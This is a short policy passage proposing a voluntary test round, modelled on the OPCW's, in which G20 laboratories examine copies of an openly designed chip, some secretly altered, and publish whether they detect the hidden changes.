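A modest first step would be a test round like the OPCW's. Laboratories from willing G20 members would receive copies of one simple, openly designed chip, some secretly altered, and would publish what they found. No government would have to reveal secrets or accept inspectors, and the results would show which countries' laboratories can detect hidden changes.
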